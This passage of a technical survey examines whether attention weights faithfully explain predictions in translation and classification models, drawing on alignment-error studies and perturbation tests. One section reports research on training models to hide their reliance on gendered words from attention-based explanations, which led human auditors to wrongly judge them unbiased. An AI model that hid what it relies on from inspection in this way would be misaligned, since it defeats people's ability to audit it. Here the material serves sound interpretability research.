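Here $\hat{f}$ is the function reconstructed from the explanation, and $d$ measures how far $\hat{f}$ is from the real function. Describing a part as "a mathematical function" would be true but would not help anyone reconstruct it, and a link to the root has much the same problem.

A narrower link doesn't meet this standard either. Suppose we know only that $N_1$ generated JUMP JUMP and linked to "jump twice". The symbol might repeat an action as many times as the command requires, or it might always write two copies. We can't tell which from the link, although they lead to different outputs for "jump thrice". To find out, we would have to compare the probabilities of the rules for $N_1$ over several different source phrases. This is fairly easy because the grammar has only ten nonterminals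 on SCAN and anyone with the trained model can compute the probability of every rule.

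## How attention weights are computed and what they leave out

In the version of Kim's grammar without contextual encoding, source words outside a node cannot affect how that node's symbol turns into text. Attention has no such restriction. Its weights come from a softmax, which never gives exactly zero, so every source position contributes something to every output word. A weight could at most indicate how much its position contributed, and that amount also depends on other factors.

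### From scores to a weighted sum

Most translation models since 2017 have been Transformers, networks built mainly from attention. The attention by which the decoder reads the encoded source is called cross-attention. Let $\mathbf{s}_t$ be the decoder's state when it is about to choose the target word at position $t$, and let $\mathbf{h}_j$ be the contextual encoding of source position $j$. The model multiplies these by three learned matrices:

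$$\mathbf{q}_t = W_Q\,\mathbf{s}_t, \qquad \mathbf{k}_j = W_K\,\mathbf{h}_j, \qquad \mathbf{v}_j = W_V\,\mathbf{h}_j$$

The results are called the query, the key and the value. The dot product of query and key gives a score for each source position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_{j'} / \sqrt{d})}$$

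Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Suppose the decoder is about to write "noir", and the scaled scores for "The dog is black" are 0, 1, 0 and 3. The weights are then about 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.81. The model uses them to add up the value vectors:

$$\mathbf{z}_t = \sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

Each layer of the decoder does this several times in parallel with different matrices, and each copy is called a head. Another matrix per head, $W_O$, converts the head's output to the format of the decoder's state. As Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out, we can apply that matrix to each value vector before adding them up. With $f^m(\mathbf{h}_j)$ for the value vector of head $m$ after this step, the layer's effect on the decoder's state is

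$$\mathbf{s}_t \;\leftarrow\; \mathbf{s}_t + \sum_m \sum_j \alpha^m_{t,j}\, f^m(\mathbf{h}_j)$$

The layer then rescales the state and passes it through a small network, and the next layer repeats the process with its own matrices. The model computes a probability for each possible next word only after the last layer. A decoder with six layers of four heads each has 24 weights linking "noir" to "black", and each weight multiplies a different vector.

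### The pictures that made attention look like an explanation

The model of Bahdanau and colleagues was much simpler, with a single set of weights for each output word. A small network scored each encoding against the decoder's previous state, and the weights multiplied the encodings directly. Bahdanau and colleagues suggested reading a weight as the probability that the target word is a translation of the corresponding source word. The training did not enforce this reading, because the model learned only to predict the next word.

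They illustrated the weights with four grids, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and brighter squares for larger weights. Most of the bright squares lay near the diagonal. For "European Economic Area", which became "zone économique européenne", they correctly ran backwards. They wrote that the grids show which source positions the model "considered more important when generating the target word". People understandably found this convincing, because the model had received no information about which words correspond, yet the grids looked much like what a bilingual person would draw. The grids also required no extra computation. The idea of alignment was there from the start. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, counts over twenty uses of "alignment" in their paper and only three of "attention".

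But four grids are a small sample, and three of them came from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words. In one grid, Li also found a spurious link between "said" and a full stop that was almost as strong as the link between "said" and "dit".

Later researchers compared attention with human alignments on whole test sets, using the alignment error rate. The annotators mark some links as sure ($S$) and a larger set, which includes the sure ones, as possible ($P$). If $A$ is the set of links that a method proposes,

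$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

To get $A$ from attention, one usually links each target word to the source word with the largest weight. Suppose this gives the right link for "Le", "chien" and "noir", but links "est" to the full stop. If the reference alignment has four sure links and no others, the error rate is $1 - (3+3)/(4+4) = 25\%$.

Researchers usually feed the model the human translation word by word instead of letting it generate its own, because the annotators' links refer to that translation. As a result, some of the weights come from steps where the model gave a higher probability to another word.

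### Large weights on short vectors

In the sum above, each weight multiplies a vector, so a large weight on a short vector adds little. Suppose one head gives a weight of 0.7 to the source sentence's end mark, whose vector $f(\mathbf{h})$ has length 0.05, and a weight of 0.3 to "black", whose vector has length 2. The end mark contributes a vector of length $0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.035$, and "black" contributes one of length $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$, which is about 17 times as long even though "black" has less than half the weight.

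Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha f(\mathbf{h})\|$, rather than the weight alone. They first tried this on BERT, a Transformer that encodes text but doesn't translate it, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The lengths of the unweighted vectors, $\|f(\mathbf{h})\|$, varied by only about 22% around their average, but this variation mattered for the mark that separates passages. Its vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06).

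Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length. The correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06, so the weights don't show that BERT discounts common words like "the".

Kobayashi and colleagues trained German–English translation Transformers and picked the layer that agreed best with human alignments. Linking each target word to the source word with the largest attention weight gave an error rate of 47.7%. Linking it to the source word with the longest weighted vector instead reduced the error rate to 41.4%.

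Length is still an incomplete measure of influence. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and later layers may not use a vector's direction. The measure describes what one attention step adds to the decoder's state, not how that addition affects the output word.

### The end tokens and the target prefix

The decoder's state $\mathbf{s}_t$ already contains information about the target prefix before cross-attention adds anything. Through this state, "chien" could determine the gender of "noir" without affecting any cross-attention weight. The weights over the source always sum to 1, however much the next word depends on the source.

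Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that the model gets around this constraint with the short vectors just described. They trained a Transformer with six layers of four heads on 1.9 million German–English sentence pairs and tested it on 508 pairs with human alignments. In the layer that agreed best with the annotators, 60.6% of the wrong links went to the source sentence's final full stop or end-of-sentence mark. At least one of these two tokens had value vectors of almost zero length, though which one varied between training runs.

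A large weight on such a token reduces how much the other source tokens contribute. In the earlier example, if the weight on the end mark rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the contribution of "black" falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The decoder's state then passes through the layer almost unchanged, and the prediction depends mostly on the target prefix.

To check this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added slight random noise to the vectors of the source words and measured how much the probability of the next target word varied. They then did the same with the target prefix. In one sentence they analysed in detail, "gentlemen" depended heavily on the prefix, especially on "ladies", while "by" depended on "begin" and "for" on "thanking". The end tokens had large attention weights at all these steps. The model writes the rare name "Burtone" in three pieces. The first piece, by contrast, depended almost entirely on the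 source, while the later pieces also drew on the ones before them.

Over the whole test set, the kinds of word that most often had more than half of their weight on the end tokens were roughly the ones that people can guess from context:

| Kind of target word | Share with most weight on the end tokens |
|---|---|
| Prepositions and similar words | 49.1% |
| Particles | 33.9% |
| Nouns | 24.0% |
| Verbs | 12.4% |
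| Determiners | 9.4% |
| Numerals | 6.8% |
| Auxiliary verbs | 4.5% |

The low figure for auxiliary verbs fits less well, since one might expect a model to guess many of them from the prefix.

When Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the weights on the end tokens to zero before choosing the largest weight, the error rate fell from 47.7% to 39.3%. So even at steps where most of the weight was on an end token, the largest remaining weight was often on the right source word. Giving more influence to heads with a larger effect on the output lowered the error rate only slightly further, to 38.5%.

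The paper's title continues with the claim that attention weights "largely explain model predictions". The argument is that a link to the end mark is an error as a translation of "for", but correctly indicates that the model wrote "for" without relying much on the source. This is a good point, and it answers some of the criticism of attention, which came mostly from studies of models with no cross-attention. But "largely explain" seems too strong for the evidence, which is mainly a close examination of one sentence and counts of word types. A large weight on an end token indicates roughly how much the source mattered, but not which word of the prefix the model relied on instead. A reader also has to know which token has the short vectors in that particular model, which the weights don't show.

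### How much comes from the source and how much from the prefix

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, divide each prediction between the two. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the score of the predicted word and passes it back through the network layer by layer. At each unit it splits the score among that unit's inputs in proportion to what they added. If three inputs added 3, 1 and −2, the first receives three quarters of the score, the second a quarter and the third nothing, because the version they use ignores negative contributions. Nothing is lost on the way back, so the shares of the source and the prefix always sum to 1:

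$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

They applied this to English–French Transformers, averaging over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source's share fell as the translation went on, with a large drop at the end-of-output token. When they replaced the prefix with the start of an unrelated sentence, the source's share dropped at every position, even when the false prefix was only one token long. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, generally relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer source words.

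The method makes the shares sum to 1, so the sum is no evidence that they are accurate. Voita and colleagues also tried a version that counts negative contributions, but rejected it because the resulting maps did not look reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep this kind of judgement out of tests of faithfulness. The broad trends, such as the fall in the source's share, are probably more reliable than any single share.

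Voita and colleagues found that, across whole translations, the source's end-of-sentence token contributed much more than any other source token, which seems to conflict with the near-zero value vectors. The two findings may be compatible, because Voita and colleagues score the token as it enters the encoder, where other positions can take in information from it, while Ferrando and Costa-jussà measure what the decoder reads at the token's position after encoding. The two studies also used different language pairs. Nobody seems to have tested both measures on the same model.

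A simpler method is to remove words. In *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) replaced one word's vector at a time with zeros and recorded how far the probability of the target word fell. They called a target word source-driven if removing a source word caused the largest fall, and prefix-driven if removing an earlier target word did. About 70% of target words were source-driven.

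They then aligned each target word with the source word whose removal did the most damage. On German–English, the error rate was 33.9% for source-driven words and 65.2% for prefix-driven ones. Part of this gap arises because prefix-driven words are harder to align in general. The word-alignment program fast_align, which uses statistics of the text, also did worse on them (38.5% against 22.6%), but the gap is about twice as large for the translation model.

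In one of their examples, the model translated a Chinese sentence as "Zheng He is a world famous navigator". Removing source words one at a time linked "a" to the Chinese word for "navigator", but when the analysis also included the target prefix, the strongest link for "a" was to "is". Cross-attention weights can't show that link either, because they cover only source positions.

### Different layers, different answers

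Someone who wants to read a Transformer's cross-attention must first choose a layer, and Li and colleagues showed in the same 2019 paper how much depends on the choice. These are the error rates for each layer of two six-layer models, in per cent, with the heads added together:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 88.4 | 72.1 | 56.7 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 94.0 |
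| Chinese–English | 73.3 | 52.7 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 86.9 | 92.1 |

The last layer, which is closest to the output, matched the annotations least closely. A baseline that needs no translation model links words that occur together in sentence pairs more often than chance would predict. Its error rate was 53.0% on German–English, slightly lower than that of every Transformer layer, and 65.7% on Chinese–English.

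There is no fixed rule for which layer to read. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019) reports 53.4% for the last layer of another German–English Transformer, compared with 94.0% for the last layer of the model above. *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero, 2019) reports 66.5% from averaging all the layers and heads of its Transformer.

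Researchers often report the layer with the lowest error rate. This is reasonable for aligning words, but when the aim is to explain the model, this choice selects the part of the computation that people judge most sensible and ignores the other layers, which also added vectors to the decoder's state.

### One set of weights for every candidate word

The model computes its attention weights before the probabilities of the next word, so, as Ding and colleagues point out, the weights are the same for every word it might write. After "Le chien", a translation model could continue with "est" ("is") or, if the sentence went on differently, with "noir" ("black"). If the weights are 0.6 on "is" and 0.3 on "black", "noir" would appear to come from "is". This matters in practice because translation systems usually consider several partial translations at once, and a word in the final output may not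 have been the most probable at that step.

Attention weights can explain at most the model's probabilities as a whole, not why it produced one word instead of another. Node alignments don't have this problem, because each link is part of a derivation and different outputs have different derivations.

Ding and colleagues propose a score that does depend on the chosen word. They take the gradient of that word's probability with respect to the vector of a source word, $\mathbf{x}_j$, and multiply it by the vector itself:

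$$\psi_j(y_t) = \frac{\partial p(y_t)}{\partial \mathbf{x}_j} \cdot \mathbf{x}_j$$

They average the result over 30 copies of the input with random noise added. On German–English, this agreed with human alignments better than attention in three kinds of network:

| Network | Attention | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 38.5% | 27.3% |
| Recurrent | 42.8% | 31.4% |
| Transformer | 53.4% | 36.4% |

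The noise is essential for the Transformer. Without it, the gradient score's error rate was 77.7%, much worse than attention's. The Transformer's attention was also more concentrated than the convolutional network's but matched the annotations less closely, so concentrated attention does not indicate a correct alignment.

Zenkel and colleagues dealt with the same problem by changing the weights afterwards. They trained an extra attention layer to predict the next word from the source, then adjusted its attention weights in three small steps to make the actual target word more probable. This reduced the error rate from 27.1% to 21.2% when they combined the two translation directions. The adjusted weights are better alignments, but the translation model did not use them to produce its output.

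### Why agreement with human alignments is not faithfulness

GIZA++, which like fast_align works from the statistics of the text, had an error rate of 21.0% on German–English, lower than that of any attention weights or gradient scores mentioned so far for that direction. It did not use the translation models, so its links cannot describe how those models work.

Each word that the decoder writes becomes its input at the next step. Kobayashi and colleagues noticed that when the model has just written "a" and is about to write "student", the early layers give large weights to "ein", the German for "a", and the later layers to "Schüler", the German for "student". So they tried linking each target word to source words using the weights from the following step, when that target word is the decoder's input. The error rate of the best layer fell from 47.7% to 29.8%, and to 25.0% when they also used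 vector lengths. But weights computed after the model has written a word cannot have contributed to the choice of that word. For this reason, Ferrando and Costa-jussà accept a higher error rate and analyse the weights from the step that produced the word.

Later methods of this kind have done better still. Li's tutorial describes a 2020 system by Chen and colleagues that also uses attention from the following step and reached 17.9%, ahead of GIZA++. This improvement is useful for word alignment, but it isn't new evidence about what caused the output.

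Human alignments also leave out real influences, such as that of "dog" on the gender of "noir", and the error rate counts a link to such a word as a mistake. Influence can also be negative, as in one German sentence that Ding and colleagues examined, where the word "nur" ("only") strongly lowered the probability of "should". Their score keeps the sign of the influence, so it doesn't link the two words, and neither would an annotator. But someone investigating the model would want to know that "nur" affected the prediction.

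Li reports that Ghader and Monz found in 2017 that attention agreed with human alignments more closely for nouns than for verbs, although their model translated verbs more accurately on average. The model apparently needed more than the matching source verb to translate a verb, so attention that departed from the human links may have helped the translation. Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment to rank methods of this type, because the correct alignment is often ambiguous. They suggest tasks with a clear answer, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

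The comparison is still useful because an odd link can be a warning about the output, even though it doesn't establish what the model relied on. Using the word-removal method, Li and colleagues found that wrong links often went with wrong translations. For source-driven words on German–English, the model's first choice differed from the human translation 24.2% of the time when the link was right and 38.3% when it was wrong.

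### What the encoder has already mixed together

Each attention weight applies to a position, but the encoding the decoder reads there carries information from more than one word. Bahdanau and colleagues noted in 2014 that each encoding contains information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words nearby. A Transformer's encoder mixes information across words again at every layer. In the earlier example, the weight of 0.81 on "black" does not show whether the encoding of "black" also supplied the gender of "dog". Even a weight of 1 on "black" would not rule out a contribution from any other source word. Contextual encoding caused the same problem for Kim's grammar, but Kim could leave it out, whereas a Transformer's encoder is designed to mix information across words.

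The most direct recent measurement comes from speech models. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) compared cross-attention with two maps of importance in models that transcribe or translate English and Italian recordings. They made the first map by blanking out random parts of the recording 20,000 times and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. For the second, they blanked out the encoder's output vectors instead. If mixing in the encoder were the only problem, attention should match the second map almost perfectly.

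The attention weights matched the map of the encoder's output better than the map of the recording, but far from perfectly. Averaged over layers and heads, their correlation with the map of the recording was between 0.49 and 0.63 for the larger models, and their correlation with the map of the encoder's output was between 0.52 and 0.75 across all models. In the smallest model, the correlation rose from 0.58 with the first map to 0.75 with the second. Mixing in the encoder therefore accounts for some of the mismatch, and the rest must have other causes, such as the lengths of the value vectors or faults in the maps.

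Papi and colleagues conclude that attention captures about half of the input's relevance, hence the "half" in their title. But their percentages are these correlations multiplied by 100. Shared variation is usually measured by the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 would mean that the two maps share a quarter of their variation, not half.

They also ranked moments in the recording by importance, removed them in that order, and measured how fast the transcript got worse. Attention scored 41.2 on this test (higher is better), and the importance map at the same resolution scored 52.9. The full map, which also distinguishes sound frequencies, scored 91.3, but attention cannot represent frequencies. The test probably favours the maps somewhat, since it blanks out parts of the recording much as the method that produced them did.

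Single heads matched the map of the recording less closely than averaged heads did. In the smallest model, the correlations of individual heads with the map ranged from about −0.02 to 0.52, while the best layer reached 0.59 with its heads averaged. Attention's big advantage is speed. Transcribing the test set and saving the weights took a few minutes, while computing the maps took between 27 hours and eight days.

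### Models with no separate cross-attention

The 2019–2021 translation studies used fairly small encoder–decoder Transformers. Many newer systems translate with a large decoder-only language model. In these models, the instructions, the source and the target prefix form one sequence, and each head spreads a single set of weights over all of it, so the weights on the source no longer sum to 1.

*AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes such a system for translating speech while the speaker is still talking. It uses attention to determine whether enough of the source has arrived to support the next words. Few heads are useful for this, so the developers had another language model, GPT-5-mini, align words in sample translations, and kept the eight heads per language pair that best matched its alignments. Choosing heads raises the same problem as choosing a layer did earlier, except that the standard for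 the choice now comes from a model.

In 78 test cases, an average of 9% of the weight went to source words that the system was allowed to use, 8% to source words that it was not yet allowed to use, and 81% to parts of the prompt outside the source. The source word with the largest weight can therefore receive only a few per cent of the total. The positions outside the source may work like the end tokens in the older models and add almost nothing, or they may hold information the model has gathered from the source. To find out, one would have to measure the value vectors at those positions, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT, and test how the translation changes without them.

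## What happens to the output when attention weights are changed

Suppose a translation model puts most of its attention weight on "black" when it writes "noir". If we move that weight to "The", rerun the rest of the step and still get "noir", the weight on "black" seems not to be why the model wrote "noir". Jain and Wallace (2019) built a test on this idea in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if weights explain a prediction, very different weights should change it. If the prediction stays the same, the two sets of weights are equally plausible explanations of it, although they point to different words.

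Their paper started a debate, mostly about text classifiers. The few tests on translation models gave more support to attention as an explanation of the output, at least for words that carry a lot of meaning.

### Different weights, same classification

Jain and Wallace's main models read a text in both directions with an LSTM and combine the encodings in a single attention layer. The tasks were classifying texts, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each test text, Jain and Wallace kept the encodings fixed and changed the attention weights.

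"Attention is not Explanation" reports two tests of what happens when attention weights are changed. The first shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was often tiny, even when one word had originally held most of the weight. The second searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). It measured difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the search came close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the emphasis moved from "waste" to "was", and the model's output stayed at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

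Such results are easy to get from a model with two classes. Let $s_j$ be the score that the final layer would give to the encoding at position $j$ by itself. The prediction is then

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j s_j\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the weighted average into a probability. Say the scores for "movie", "waste" and "time" are −4, −5 and −4.6. Weights of 0.4 on "movie" and 0.6 on "waste" give an average of −4.6, and so does a weight of 1 on "time". Both produce a probability of 0.01. An average review in the IMDb film dataset has 179 words, so its weights can vary in 178 independent ways, and holding the prediction fixed removes only one of them.

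"Time" might have such a negative score because the LSTM mixed information from "waste" into its encoding. In that case, both sets of weights would draw on information from "waste", and it would be a mistake to assume that each position represents only its own word. Jain and Wallace also suspected that the encoder played a part, because attention weights agreed better with other measures of importance when a simpler encoder kept the words separate.

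The weights mattered more when a few words determined the answer. One task was to identify from hospital notes whether a patient had diabetes. For patients the model classified as diabetic, changing the weights changed the prediction, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) deleted attention weights instead of moving them. Their models sorted questions and reviews into five or ten classes. After setting a weight to zero, they rescaled the others to sum to 1, because otherwise the mixture would shrink in a way that never happened in training. Deleting the largest weight usually changed the class probabilities more than deleting a random one. But in the models with recurrent encoders and attention over sentences, neither deletion changed the predicted class in 84–90% of documents, depending on the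 dataset. A document may contain several sentences that are each enough to classify it.

Serrano and Smith also deleted weights from the largest down until the model's predicted class changed, which often meant deleting a large share of them. Deleting weights in order of their gradient, meaning how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight, usually changed the class after fewer deletions. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer deletions on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. When they removed the encoder, far fewer deletions were enough, and the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. This is good evidence that much of the trouble comes from the encoder mixing information between words before attention is applied.

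### Weights that a trained model would produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made two objections to Jain and Wallace's search. First, the search detaches the attention weights from the part of the network that computes them and picks new weights separately for each text, so there may be no single trained model that produces them. Second, an explanation can be correct without being the only possible one. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged both points as complications.

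The second objection applies equally to node alignments, since WALK JUMP JUMP has two derivations with different phrase links. But the grammar assigns each derivation a probability, while attention assigns none to alternative sets of weights. The model computed its output using one set of attention weights, not the alternatives a researcher finds later.

To answer the first objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the first model's predictions with different weights. For each text, the loss was

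$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the adversary's prediction $\hat{y}_a$ is from the original $\hat{y}_b$. The second rewards it for moving its weights $\alpha_a$ away from the original weights $\alpha_b$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. On IMDb, one adversary reached an average divergence of 0.41 from the original weights, while its predictions differed by only 0.014 and were just as accurate. So models can have quite different weights and nearly the same predictions. In most of the datasets, though, pushing the weights further apart changed the predictions more than expected from the text-by-text search.

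Some of the original datasets were poor tests. When Wiegreffe and Pinter made all the weights equal, the F1 score for telling world news from business news fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing weights that the model barely needs can't reveal much about attention. They also retrained the ordinary model from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between runs that the differences Jain and Wallace's search found looked less remarkable.

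Finally, they gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours, and measured its F1 score:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
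| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly pick out informative words, and the adversary's weights do so much less well, except on the anemia task. This does not make the original weights more faithful, because the adversary may have moved information to other positions before applying attention. Its weights would then correctly describe which positions it uses but be useless to a network that processes each word separately.

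*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that the adversary has to copy the original model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. This pushes the adversary towards the same patterns in the data and hence similar weights, so a wider search might find more alternatives. However, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same adversarial training on question answering and sentence-pair tasks and could not get different weights. The adversary's success may therefore be specific to classification.

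Wiegreffe and Pinter's conclusion is more cautious than their title. They say the adversarial results are a reason for caution for anyone who expects attention to provide the one true explanation of a prediction, but that the weights can still serve as plausible explanations. The two sides therefore hold fairly similar views on faithfulness.

### Models trained to hide what they use

An auditor would look at the weights a model actually produces, not at ones a researcher has substituted. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, therefore trained models to keep their weights off chosen words while still using them. If $m_j$ is 1 for a forbidden word and 0 for any other, the training adds the penalty

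$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_j \alpha_j m_j\Big)$$

which grows as more weight falls on forbidden words.

One task was to tell physicians from surgeons by their biographies without using gendered words such as "she" and "Mr." An ordinary LSTM model put 50.3% of its attention weight on these words and was 96.4% accurate. Penalising this weight reduced it to 0.08% without changing accuracy. Replacing the words with neutral ones lowered accuracy to 93.3%, so the penalised model was almost certainly still using them. Three graduate students looked at 50 examples with each kind of weights. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of predictions when they saw the ordinary weights and none when they saw the penalised ones. They trusted the penalised weights nearly as much, rating them 2.67 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary weights.

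The clearest evidence comes from an artificial sequence-to-sequence task in which the model swaps the words within each pair in a random sequence, so each output word has exactly one possible source. The ordinary model put 94.5% of its attention weight on that source word. With a strong penalty on that weight, the model put 0.03% there but still got 99.8% of the output right. It could not have guessed the output from a vocabulary of 1,000 random words, so it must have used the source words despite their near-zero weights.

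In some runs of the artificial tasks, the attention weight was one or two positions away from the right word, and in others it was all on the first encoding. The recurrent encoder had carried the information to those positions. When Pruthi and colleagues took a classifier penalised for putting attention on pronouns and set its weights on them to exactly zero, it still identified the gender in over 99% of biographies. With the same change, a model with no recurrent encoder did so in only about 50%. That model had learned longer vectors for the pronouns, so a tiny weight had been enough to pass on the gender.

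Pruthi and colleagues also trained an English–German translation model, forbidding the source word that fast_align linked to each target word:

| Model | Weight on the linked words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 20.6% | 24.4 |
| Mild penalty | 7.0% | 23.7 |
| Strong penalty | 1.1% | 20.6 |
| Equal weights | 5.9% | 18.5 |
| No attention | 0% | 14.9 |

With the mild penalty, the linked words got about as little weight as they would if all words were weighted equally, but the translations scored more than 5 BLEU higher than with equal weights. A model can therefore translate well while giving little weight to the linked words. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models, because the penalty trained this one to give those words less weight.

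The same trick would be harder in Kim's grammar without contextual encoding, which could hide a source word mainly through its choice of symbols.

### Changing the weights of a translation model

*Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2019) applied Jain and Wallace's idea to an LSTM model that translates German into English. A translation model chooses among tens of thousands of words rather than two classes. Its attention mixes a few dozen vectors with hundreds of entries each, so changing the weights almost always changes the mixture the decoder receives. If the output word stays the same, it does so despite a real change in the decoder's input.

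At each step, Moradi and colleagues changed the weights, checked whether the model still chose the same word, and restored the original weights before going on. This kept a change at one step from affecting later words. They used three changes that contradict the original explanation: shuffling the weights so that a different source word came first, making them all equal, and removing the largest. The remaining two in this table only probe how the model works:

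| Change to the weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 33% | 6% |
| Make all equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| Set all to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Keep only the largest | 71% | 83% |

Function words here are words such as "the" and "of", plus punctuation and the end-of-sentence token. They made up 68% of the 139,465 output tokens (by coincidence the same figure as in the table). Across all tokens, then, at least one contradictory set of weights gave the same output about 53% of the time.

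In one example, the model wrote "accessible" with most of its attention weight on the German "verfügbar" ("available"). It still wrote "accessible" when "verfügbar" had no weight and "alle" ("everyone") had the most.

The figures of 68% and 21% are lower bounds on how often such weights exist. One set is enough to show that they exist for a word, but ruling them out would require trying every possible set. Moradi and colleagues tried three kinds, so a better search could only raise the figures.

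These figures can overstate how often attention played no part in choosing the word, because the test checks only whether the same word comes first. If removing the largest weight cuts a word's probability from 0.9 to 0.4 and no other word overtakes it, the test counts the word as kept, even though the weight made a large difference. A change that large would exceed Jain and Wallace's limit of 0.01.

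Removing the largest attention weight changed 85% of content words, and keeping only the largest preserved 83%. For most content words, the position with the largest weight was close to both necessary and sufficient. The two percentages resemble the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores that DeYoung and colleagues proposed, but they count changed words and apply to the encodings instead of the source words. The encoding at a position may also contain information from other words, so the results support attention as a record of which positions the decoder relied on, and only indirectly as a record of which words.

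Many of the content words that didn't change complete a familiar phrase. "Bit" stayed the same in 88% of its occurrences, "course" in 87% and "thank" in 83%, compared with 29% for "just". The target prefix alone makes "bit" likely after "a little" and "course" likely after "of".

The model still produced the end-of-sentence token in 94% of cases after the attention weights were changed. Moradi and colleagues cite earlier work that found units in translation networks that track the output's length, and suggest that these units determine when the model stops. If a model stops early and leaves part of the source untranslated, its attention weights at that step are therefore a poor guide to the cause.

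Function words still depend on the source. When all the attention weights were set to zero, only 9% of function words were preserved, all of them commas. Equal weights preserved 53%, so an unweighted average of the source representations is often enough.

### Training a translation model to depend on its weights

Moradi and colleagues went on to treat this sensitivity as something to measure and improve. In *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021), they define the faithfulness of a model's attention as

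$$F = \frac{\text{output tokens that change in every test}}{\text{all output tokens}}$$

The tests make the same three changes as before, except that for shuffling it is enough if the output changes in at least one of several tries. Following Jacovi and Goldberg, the tests measure faithfulness as a matter of degree and do not use human alignments.

They then trained an ordinary model further with an extra term in the loss, $\log p(\hat{y} \mid x, \alpha')$, where $\hat{y}$ is the word the model chose with its own attention weights and $\alpha'$ is an altered set of those weights. Minimising this term makes the chosen word improbable under the altered weights. Training from scratch with this term worked badly, because the model first has to learn which translations are good.

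| | Content words | Function words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–English, ordinary | 78% | 33% | 19.7 |
| Czech–English, with the extra term | 89% | 82% | 20.4 |
| German–English, ordinary | 76% | 32% | 24.9 |
| German–English, with the extra term | 89% | 86% | 25.2 |

The baseline model translated the German for "it's all here, it's all online" as "it's all right it's all online". The new model correctly wrote "here", perhaps because it relied less on which English words usually follow each other. The BLEU gains are small but statistically significant, so the extra dependence on attention at least did not make the translations worse.

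Concentrating attention on fewer words did not make it more faithful in Moradi and colleagues' experiments, although it is commonly thought to make attention explain more. They trained a model to concentrate its weights, which halved the weights' entropy (a measure of how spread out they are). Faithfulness stayed the same on German–English and fell from 78% to 73% for content words on Czech–English. The model trained for faithfulness had slightly more spread-out weights than the ordinary one.

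The higher scores are less impressive than they look, because the training rewards the model for changing its output in the same kinds of test that produce the scores. The model might learn to write something else whenever it receives a flat or shuffled mixture, in which case its ordinary weights would be no better as an account of which source words it used. There is some evidence against this, since training on shuffled weights alone also raised the share of function words that changed under equal weights, from 48% to 97% on both language pairs. However, the training does not stop the encoder from mixing words, so a highly sensitive model could still get information about "waste" from the position of "time".

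Moradi and colleagues tested models with a single set of attention weights and left Transformers for future work. They expected larger models to score worse, because a decoder that is better at predicting the next word depends less on attention.

### Adding attention in language models

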